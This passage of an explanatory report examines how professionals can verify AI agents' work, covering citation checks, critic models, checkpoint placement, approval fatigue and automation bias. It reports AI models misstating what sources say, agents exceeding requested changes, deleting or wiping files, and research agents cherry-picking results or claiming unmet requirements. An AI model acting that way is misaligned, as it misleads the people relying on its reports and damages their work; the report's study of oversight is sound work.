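A reference can also be real but belong to a different case. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, which is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. A reviewer who checks only that the citation exists would pass it. Asking a model to confirm the case from memory is no substitute for a search. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without database access, and the best scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing citations.

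A reviewer should expect to spend the most time checking whether each cited source supports the specific claim. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that AI systems invent fewer references once they can search the web, but still cite real sources that don't support the claim. It cites a study by Onweller and colleagues that found this problem in roughly a quarter to a half of citations. The study looked at general research tools, so the rate for legal briefs may be quite different.

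For the third question, lawyers use citators, which list later decisions that cite a case and flag those that overrule or criticise it. The main ones are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, and their coverage differs slightly. According to UNC Law Library, in June 2026 Shepard's listed 289 citations of the New York sanctions decision by other courts, and KeyCite listed 265. A flag is only a reason to read further, since the later court may have overruled a point that the brief doesn't use. Rules about invented citations may not cover this question. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but an overruled case could arguably meet both conditions.

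### What the four questions miss

All four questions are about citations already in the brief, so a brief could pass every one and still leave out the case that decides the dispute. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models notice flaws in chains of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest to spot. The chains were not legal briefs, but there is little reason to think a missing precedent would be easier to notice.

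The reviewer needs something to compare the draft with. When an AI tool lists the risks in a company's accounts, the FRC suggests that the auditor might think through the possible risks independently. A lawyer could similarly write down the authorities and counterarguments they expect before opening the draft, since a fluent draft may make it harder to think of what it leaves out. They could also search the opponent's papers and the citator's list of later cases. US lawyers have an extra reason to search, because their conduct rules require them to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. These checks repeat some of the research that the agent was supposed to spare the lawyer.

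A test for a weak argument is even harder to write. As Verma notes, lawyers also weigh whether a case is binding or only persuasive and how closely its facts match, and two good lawyers can weigh these differently. The standard can require the reviewer to write down the other side's best answer and the page where the brief addresses it. That would expose a brief that never addresses it, but two reviewers could still disagree about whether the reply is good enough, so the lawyer who signs has to decide.

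### What software can check first

Software can run many checks before a person opens the document. A schema, a set of rules for the form of an output, can reject a claim that lacks the defendant's address or contains a future date. A calculator can recompute interest, tests can check code, and a search tool can look up every citation in a brief. The FRC recommends fixed rules of this kind to complement language models, whose behaviour is less predictable.

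These checks are only as independent as their inputs. If the calculator takes the invoice date from the agent's draft and that date is wrong, it will confirm the wrong interest. It has to take the date from the invoice, and if the invoice is a scan, a program other than the agent has to read it first. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness.

Checking whether a case supports a claim requires a language model, and results so far are mixed. Verma tested fourteen model configurations on real citations that had been corrupted in different ways. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but when only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In about two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined from GPT-5, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly"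 or "explicitly" stated something it did not. A reviewer should therefore see the cited passage itself, since the model's explanation may be invented.

Stricter instructions improved detection but also increased false alarms. When Verma told the models to check for the quoted words and ignore similarity of topic, GPT-4.1's detection of wrong pages in court opinions rose from 38% to 66%, while its false alarm rate on valid citations doubled to 23%. Newer models may do better, but progress was uneven even within the study, where Claude Opus 4.6 detected fewer wrong pages than two less capable Anthropic models.

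Liu and colleagues built an agent that could search a case database and the web, and tested it on excerpts from briefs in which they had planted errors. With GPT-5, it found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because many free copies of decisions lack page numbers. About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms with Opus 4.8 but found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained a planted error. A much smaller share of the citations in a careful firm's briefs would contain errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

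Even so, such a tool could save a lot of reading. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and three give the wrong page. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of wrong pages in Verma's briefs and wrongly flagged 11.9% of valid citations. At those rates, a lawyer would open about 14 flagged pages and find two or three errors. A lawyer who read only the flagged pages would miss any error the tool passed. Neither study tested whether software can tell that a case is no longer good law.

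### A second model as critic

A firm can also ask a language model to criticise the agent's work in general. The FRC believes this can be useful even if the critic uses the same model as the agent with different instructions, but it expects more benefit from a different model. A critic that resembles the agent may share its errors because developers train similar models on similar data. The critic may also have only the documents that the agent selected.

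Suppose the debt-claim agent produces 30 faulty documents each month, and ten of them contain a date that the model misread from a poor scan. A critic built on the same model misreads all ten dates and catches 80% of the other 20 errors, so it finds 16 of the 30. Running the critic again might find most of the remaining four, but it would find none of the ten misread dates, however many times the firm ran it.

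Researchers have started to measure how much models' errors overlap. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal logic, then compared pairs of wrong translations. Using two different logical languages instead of one reduced the share of pairs that were wrong in the same way from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks, and from 10% to 6% on another. Models from different developers may share fewer errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked other systems' work, and their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. That is encouraging for firms that use models from several developers, although these figures compare the checkers with each other and not with the agent whose work they check.

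A firm could test its critic the way *Verification Mirage* (2026) did with questions about medical images. That study hid which model had written each wrong answer and checked whether a critic accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors. The comparison distinguishes a critic that shares the agent's blind spots from one that is lenient towards every model.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of ways to organise such checks. A harness is an agent's scaffolding. The researchers compared 17 designs on seven coding models. Some designs told the agent at the start to verify its work, or reminded it as it worked. Others stopped the agent when it tried to finish and made it check again. In the last group, a separate critic with no memory of the work received the task and the agent's changes.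 The critic could run its own tests but not alter anything, and the agent then made repairs.

The agents worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts planned for each task. Without extra verification, they solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs. For each type, the table gives the range of average gains across designs, in percentage points, and the cost relative to no extra verification.

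| Type of check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Self-check at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

The separate critic was the most reliable improvement for the money. In one task, an agent translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tested a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the old one did not. Self-checking sometimes made results worse. One agent, told to verify its work, deleted a repository to prepare for another test, didn't restore it properly, and failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Using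 four critics working separately instead of one raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by another 3.1 points and total cost by about a third.

Giving the critic the full record of the agent's steps helped on Terminal-Bench, made no consistent difference on SWE-bench, and did worse than giving it only the changes when human raters judged visual work such as games. It also raised the critic's own cost on the coding tasks by 29–43%. In the argument about California's rules, these results give some support to comparing the output with the task rather than retracing every step.

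The study doesn't show whether a critic from the agent's own model family is worse. All seven agents had the same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, and two of them were also Qwen models. Averaged over the four critic designs, those two gained the most on Terminal-Bench, about 15 and 10 points, but only about 1 and 4 on SWE-bench. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The larger problem for other professions is that these critics could run the program and see whether it failed, while a critic of a legal brief can usually offer only another opinion. Even with the best design, the agents failed more than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so a critic's approval is a poor reason for a professional to sign.

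### The FRC's guidance for auditors

The FRC's March 2026 guidance on audit quality is the fullest attempt by a professional regulator to work through these choices. It divides the risks of an AI tool into three kinds. First, the output may be deficient. Second, the output may be sound but an auditor may misuse it, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. Third, the firm's methodology may allow a use of the tool that breaches auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor follows instructions. The last two are easy to leave out of a verification standard, because a reviewer who examines only the output would find nothing wrong.

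The FRC lists four ways to mitigate deficient outputs: system design, certification (which includes testing the system before use), staff training and governance, and human review. A firm may rely more on some of these than on others. Review can be lighter if a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. It may have to be heavier if staff write their own prompts, because central tests are then a weaker guide to how the tool will perform. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more deficient outputs from an AI procedure if the audit as a whole carries less risk than it would under the alternatives.

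Lotz and Wenzel compare this kind of testing to the way a hospital validates a laboratory analyser against reference samples and then doesn't recheck it at every use. The comparison works only for a fixed task. A research agent gets a different task each time, and nobody yet knows how to validate it in the same way. They suggest validating each tool an agent uses, which leaves a person to review the agent's choice of tools. The FRC's two examples are both close to fixed tasks.

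In the first, a tool summarises a company's board minutes so that the auditor can look for risks. It summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them, and combines the results, citing the minutes for each point. The auditor must still read the minutes. The imaginary firm considered a more complex system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models were consistent enough. Because the auditor reads the minutes, the firm can accept a higher error rate when it certifies the tool. The tool helps the auditor focus and may offer an insight they would have missed, but it probably doesn't save many hours.

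In the second example, a tool replaces most of the auditor's reading. It extracts terms from revenue contracts that may signal a misstatement, such as refunds or contingent payments, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, though the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know of the company, and the tool refers doubtful points to a person. The firm therefore depends on testing the tool beforehand, including on deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it refers them to a person. The firm also consults specialists on the scoring weights and the threshold.

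The weakness is that auditors could miss a risky contract with a low score. The firm trains them to look for signs, while testing the selected contracts, that the others are riskier than expected. Checking a few of the unselected contracts at random seems a more direct way to find the risky ones.

The FRC's guidance is incomplete as a verification standard because it repeatedly leaves the amount of testing and review to "professional judgement", so two firms could follow it and run very different tests. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collects other complaints from some auditors. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried" in a single paragraph. The guidance mentions the term in several places, but only in passing, so his criticism is still fair. He also wanted advice on what to ask vendors,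 since most AI in auditing comes as a feature of software that firms already use.

His colleague Ian Pay pointed out that small firms don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes. By the FRC's reasoning, a firm that can't test a tool thoroughly should review the tool's outputs more closely, but small firms have the fewest people to do that review.

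## Where in an agent's work should a person step in?

A verification standard specifies what a reviewer should check, but not when. By the time the solicitor in the debt-claim example catches a misread invoice date in the finished claim, the agent may already have sent the debtor two letters based on that date. An earlier check would have stopped those letters, but would also have interrupted hundreds of cases in which the date was right.

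### Five places for a checkpoint

| Checkpoint | Errors it can catch | What it costs | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, a task the agent should not attempt | Little reading, but the agent has to wait before it starts | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it |
| Review of an intermediate result | A wrong fact or choice, before later steps build on it | An interruption in every run, including the correct ones | Anything that goes wrong afterwards |
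| Approval before an irreversible or outward action | A wrong recipient, sum or attachment, while there is still time to stop it | A delay to each action, and fatigue if there are many | Earlier errors that the request does not show |
| Review of the finished output | Anything that a comparison with the evidence exposes | The longest single read, plus rework if an early step was wrong | Evidence the agent left out, and actions it took on the way |
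| Retrospective review | Patterns across many cases, and errors that only the results reveal | Corrections, apologies and sometimes compensation | Harm that nobody reports, and steps that nobody recorded |

Requiring a person to approve an agent's plan can stop a run that is heading the wrong way. Agents seem to go the wrong way often, at least in software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach before the agent acts, but the agent can still do more than the plan says.

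The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed planned tasks with their agents partly so that they would have less to review and repair later. Many then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. This is risky because agents stray from their plans. One developer described how an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. Even when an agent follows the plan, the plan doesn't reveal mistakes in the work. For example, a plan to read the invoice date and then calculate the interest won't show that the agent misread the date.

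Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can reveal problems that no earlier checkpoint would. If three debtors reply in one week that they have already paid part of the debt, the firm learns that its agent misses part-payments. Tracing the cause requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

### How errors build up over a long task

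Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of making an error at each, independently of the others. About 18% of runs would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20). With 50 steps, about 39% would. If the solicitor reviewed only the finished output of the 20-step task and caught 60% of the faulty runs, about 7% of all runs would still go out with an error.

The invented debt-claim agent does much better than this. If it takes 20 steps to produce a document, its 3% error rate works out to about one error in every 660 steps. That figure assumes the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are. One bad scan can spoil the date, the sum and the debtor's name together. When mistakes cluster like this, the same average number of mistakes means fewer faulty runs, but more mistakes in each.

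Finding an error late also adds work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually looked at the final result, and if it was wrong, they inspected each step from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

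The researchers used this pattern to build a model that calculates when a person should check the agent's work. For each possible checkpoint, the model starts with the time needed to confirm the result. For each step where the first error could have occurred, it then adds the probability of that error multiplied by the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the later steps. With the same 1% chance of error at each step, the first error falls on step *m* with probability 0.99^(*m*−1) × 0.01. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

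A simplified calculation shows how much rework an extra checkpoint saves. It assumes that every check finds every error and every repair works the first time. With a single check at the end of the 20-step task, an average of 2.0 steps per run must be redone. Adding a check after step 10 reduces that to 1.1. The extra check nearly halves the rework, but it saves less than one step per run, and somebody has to make the check every time. If the agent had a 10% chance of error at each step, the same check would save almost four steps. So when an agent is reliable, saving time is a weak reason for interrupting it. A stronger reason is that an error might reach people outside the organization, or become harder to see, before the final check.

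Zhou and colleagues also tested their approach on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person worked both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The agents' mistakes were drawn from real failures, but the researchers decided in advance when the mistakes would occur and how accurate the agents would be, so the time saved might be quite different in an office.

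The model also assumes that once a person has approved a step, everything before it is correct, which is dangerous for a professional. If the solicitor approves a misread date at an intermediate checkpoint, anyone who later looks for the error will start after the point where it happened. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those, they had noticed something was off but expected the agent to correct itself.

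Intermediate corrections also create extra work that the model leaves out. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. One found that redirecting an agent in the middle of a run didn't work, and would instead stop it and start again with a better prompt.

### When a final review is enough

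A final review is enough if the reviewer can confirm that the output is right without retracing the agent's steps, and if the agent does nothing before the review that a person might need to stop.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of a result that can be checked without knowing how it was found. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a knot theory collaboration at Google DeepMind in which neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved them. Nobody could explain how the networks had found the patterns, but the proofs didn't depend on that explanation. Some professional work is similar. If an agent matches a company's payments to its invoices, an accountant with the complete bank statement can check that each payment appears once and that the totals agree, whatever order the agent worked in.

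Experimental research is different because faults can be hard to see in the finished paper. Mo describes a study by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: choosing favourable test data, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the best results afterwards. All four were easy to overlook in the paper, and finding them required the systems' logs and code. For example, a paper that reports the best of 50 experiments may contain only true figures, but a reader would still need to know about the other 49.

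A solicitor who has the invoice and the client's bank records can check the sum in a debt claim much as the accountant checks the reconciliation. Finding out whether the agent overlooked an email in which the debtor disputed the goods is more like checking the research paper, and the reviewer has to look at the correspondence or at a record of which messages the agent opened.

Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study tried to check their code with tests instead of reading it. One argued that if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. This is right in principle, but somebody still has to review the tests, and tests of the code don't cover the agent's other actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

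### Approval fatigue

Requiring an agent to ask before each potentially harmful action leads to approval fatigue, meaning that people scrutinize actions less as they are asked to approve more of them. Approval fatigue differs from automation bias, which can affect even the first approval of the day.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports ranged from confirmed losses, including whole drives wiped, to weaknesses that had caused no known harm. User review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request for approval gave too little information to judge it. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code that file contains.

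The 105 reports can't be used to estimate how often human review fails, because people post about the files they lost, not about the requests they sensibly refused. In most of the cases, the problem was also that nobody was reviewing the actions individually. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the reports how many users were worn down and how many never meant to read the requests.

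Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that even conscientious developers approve agents' actions without close review. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't, by 70% to 43%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

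The survey relies on developers' own accounts, and its sample was not representative. It also didn't measure whether scrutiny declined over a day, so it is evidence of inattentive approval rather than of fatigue. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to give inattentive approval to four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Showing reviewers the changes may therefore help, perhaps by giving them something definite to judge, although cautious developers may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to scrutinize actions.

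In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Turan (2026) models how reviewer fatigue would affect safety. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

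The reviewer starts out perfect and stays so up to a certain capacity, *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. In symbols, after *n* requests:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests but only one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because they were never sent or because the reviewer was too tired to notice them.

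| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity in the table, asking the reviewer about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them, because routine requests used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones.

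This result comes from a simulation with no human participants, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. A reviewer with a capacity of 125 would have seen everything and missed nothing, so the model supports hiring a second reviewer as much as it supports sending fewer requests. The high shares of danger let through are also partly due to a risk score that performs poorly on hard cases, and a firm that sends fewer requests relies on that score to choose the right actions for review. Still, the model is useful for design because it illustrates how unnecessary requests can reduce the value of necessary ones.

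Systems can request approval less often in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Other systems let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut its coding agent's approval requests by 84%. However, a sandbox protects only what its settings prevent the agent from reaching. Reducing the number of requests also doesn't make the remaining ones more informative, and most approval requests in products on the market still show little more than a raw command.

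A user can also give standing permission for a type of action. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an analysis by Michael and Roesner found that permission set in advance may not fit a later context. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that each permission be limited to a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. For the debt-claim agent, permission to "send the standard reminder to the address on the approved record" might be acceptable, but permission to "send emails" would be too broad.

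### A rule for placing checkpoints

Reversibility is a good place to start because it separates actions that must wait for a person from those a person can review later. Zhong and colleagues found that, among file-damage reports with enough information to tell, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

One proposed remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete without asking, since the originals are still there. It has to ask before reading a protected secret, such as a password, because reading can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.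 The tests are small and were run by the people who built the system, but the principle is sound. A law firm can apply it cheaply by keeping everything the agent writes in a drafts folder with no connection to the outgoing post or the court's filing system.

The severity of a mistake matters as well as whether it can be undone. A polite reminder sent two days early can't be recalled, but it does little harm. AWS takes both into account by letting agents read information freely, requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

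This works for security but is incomplete for professional work. The debt-claim agent can misread an invoice date without changing or disclosing anything, so AWS's scheme would let that step go ahead without review. The rule also needs to consider how easily a person could find the mistake later:

- If an action would be hard to undo and could cause serious harm, a person approves it beforehand.
- If a serious mistake would be hard to see in the finished output, a person checks for it as soon as the agent has produced the result in question, with the original evidence alongside.
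- If a mistake would be easy to see and the work is still in draft, the review can wait until the output is finished.
- If a mistake would be minor and easy to correct, the firm can review the work after release.

Professional rules may require additional checkpoints, which the firm can't waive under its own rule. California's guidance, for example, would require a lawyer to approve every court document, even if the document would be easy to correct.

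### The debt-claim agent from intake to filing

Applied to the invented firm, the rule gives the following checkpoints:

| Stage | Can the firm undo a mistake? | How serious is it? | How easy is it to see later? | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent extracts the sum, dates, debtor and payments | Yes, until something goes out | High, because everything depends on these facts | Hard from the draft alone | A paralegal compares the facts with the invoice, correspondence and bank records |
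| The agent proposes whether and how to pursue the debt | Yes | High | Fairly easy with the facts in view | The solicitor approves the plan |
| The agent sends a polite reminder | No, but an apology usually repairs it | Low | Easy | Retrospective review |
| The agent sends a letter before action | No | Fairly high | Easy against the approved facts | Approval before sending |
| The agent interprets the debtor's reply | Yes | High if the debtor disputes the claim | Hard without the reply itself | The solicitor reads the reply beside the agent's proposed response |
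| The agent drafts the claim | Yes | High | Easy for the sum, harder for omissions | Full review against the verification standard |
| The agent files the claim | Only with cost and delay | High | Easy, but too late | The solicitor approves the exact version they reviewed |

The paralegal's check does the most to stop errors from accumulating. If it took two minutes per case (again an invented figure), checking 1,000 cases a month would take about 33 hours. The firm should then store the approved facts where the agent can't change them. Software can compare every later letter and claim with that record, so the solicitor doesn't have to check the same date four times. The solicitor still needs to look at the original documents in the final review, in case the paralegal approved a mistake.

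The solicitor can review the finished claim and approve its filing in one sitting, as long as the system cancels the approval if anything changes afterwards. The approval screen should show the defendant, the sum, the supporting documents and any changes since the last review. AWS also advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted so they don't have to search logs.

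The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the system asks someone else or falls back on a safe option, typically blocking the action. Most claims can safely wait another day, but if the legal deadline for bringing a claim is tomorrow, blocking the filing could permanently lose the client the whole debt. The agent should therefore send such cases to the solicitor well before the deadline, and to a named second solicitor if the first doesn't reply.

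## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

The debt-claim example assumes that the solicitor catches 60% of the agent's material errors. That figure is invented, but every checkpoint in the workflow depends on the real one. Researchers have measured detection mainly in medicine, which has many old cases with known answers. In most of their experiments with AI, reviewers caught far fewer than 60% of the errors.

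The usual explanation is automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a commission error as accepting a wrong output without evaluating it, and an omission error as missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. A solicitor makes a commission error by signing for a sum that the invoice contradicts, and an omission error by overlooking a part-payment because the agent didn't mention it.

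### Physicians and cited answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it relies on. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

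Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. But in cases where a physician had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed, physicians kept their answer 92% of the time when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, and only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did.

The published counts show how both results can be true:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
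|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The rise in accuracy is measured over all 736 decisions, but the fall in resistance is measured over only the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA disagreed. Physicians corrected 110 mistakes after seeing CORA's answer and gave up 17 right answers when it was wrong. Corrections far outnumbered these losses because CORA was usually right.

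Trusting the citations was also sensible most of the time. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. A physician who trusted answers with supporting citations would do well on average but would be least careful when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. No passage could have supported a wrong answer, so physicians who thought one did must have misread it. Chanda and colleagues suspect that these passages covered the right disease or drug but did not support the specific answer.

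The difference between 92% (23 of 25 decisions) and 35% (8 of 23 other decisions) is less certain than the overall gain. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the deference. Perhaps the wrong answers with plausible sources came up on harder questions, where physicians were already unsure. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may account for part of the overall gain.

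### When reviewers make correct work wrong

The same table can also describe a review, with CORA as the agent and the physician as the reviewer. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right, a false correction rate of about 10%.

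After the physicians' review, 17.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 12.5% of CORA's own answers. The physicians still did better with CORA than without it. In 61 of the 67 false corrections, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three other randomised trials, in which adding a physician didn't reliably improve on the AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, access to GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients but took more time, and physicians with GPT-4 didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not better than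 the AI alone.

These results are weak evidence for removing the physician from a clinic, because the questions in Chanda and colleagues' study contained all the facts needed, whereas a real physician can examine the patient and ask about something the file leaves out. The results do show that a review can make the output worse, which most descriptions of human oversight ignore. The risk is probably greatest when reviewers replace the agent's judgement with their own. For example, a solicitor who rewrites the agent's legal argument from memory may make many more false corrections than one who changes a sum only after finding a different figure on the invoice.

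### A better display

If reviewers miss errors because the agent's record is hard to follow, a clearer record should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, which lets people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

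In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. Participants and the agent together failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

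The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are probably more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a price, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

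For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy differed because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

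The clearest change was in confidence. When participants missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it had not. Many participants also checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

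The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest improvement in detection. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that reviewers who work faster and feel more confident are catching more mistakes. In the debt-claim system, a tick should appear beside "sum correct" only after software has compared the sum with the approved facts, never because the agent says it checked.

Explanations have a similar record in medicine. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Another study that year found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

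### Mammograms and patient messages

Radiologists have worked with computer advice for much longer than lawyers have. In the best-known experiment on automation bias among radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

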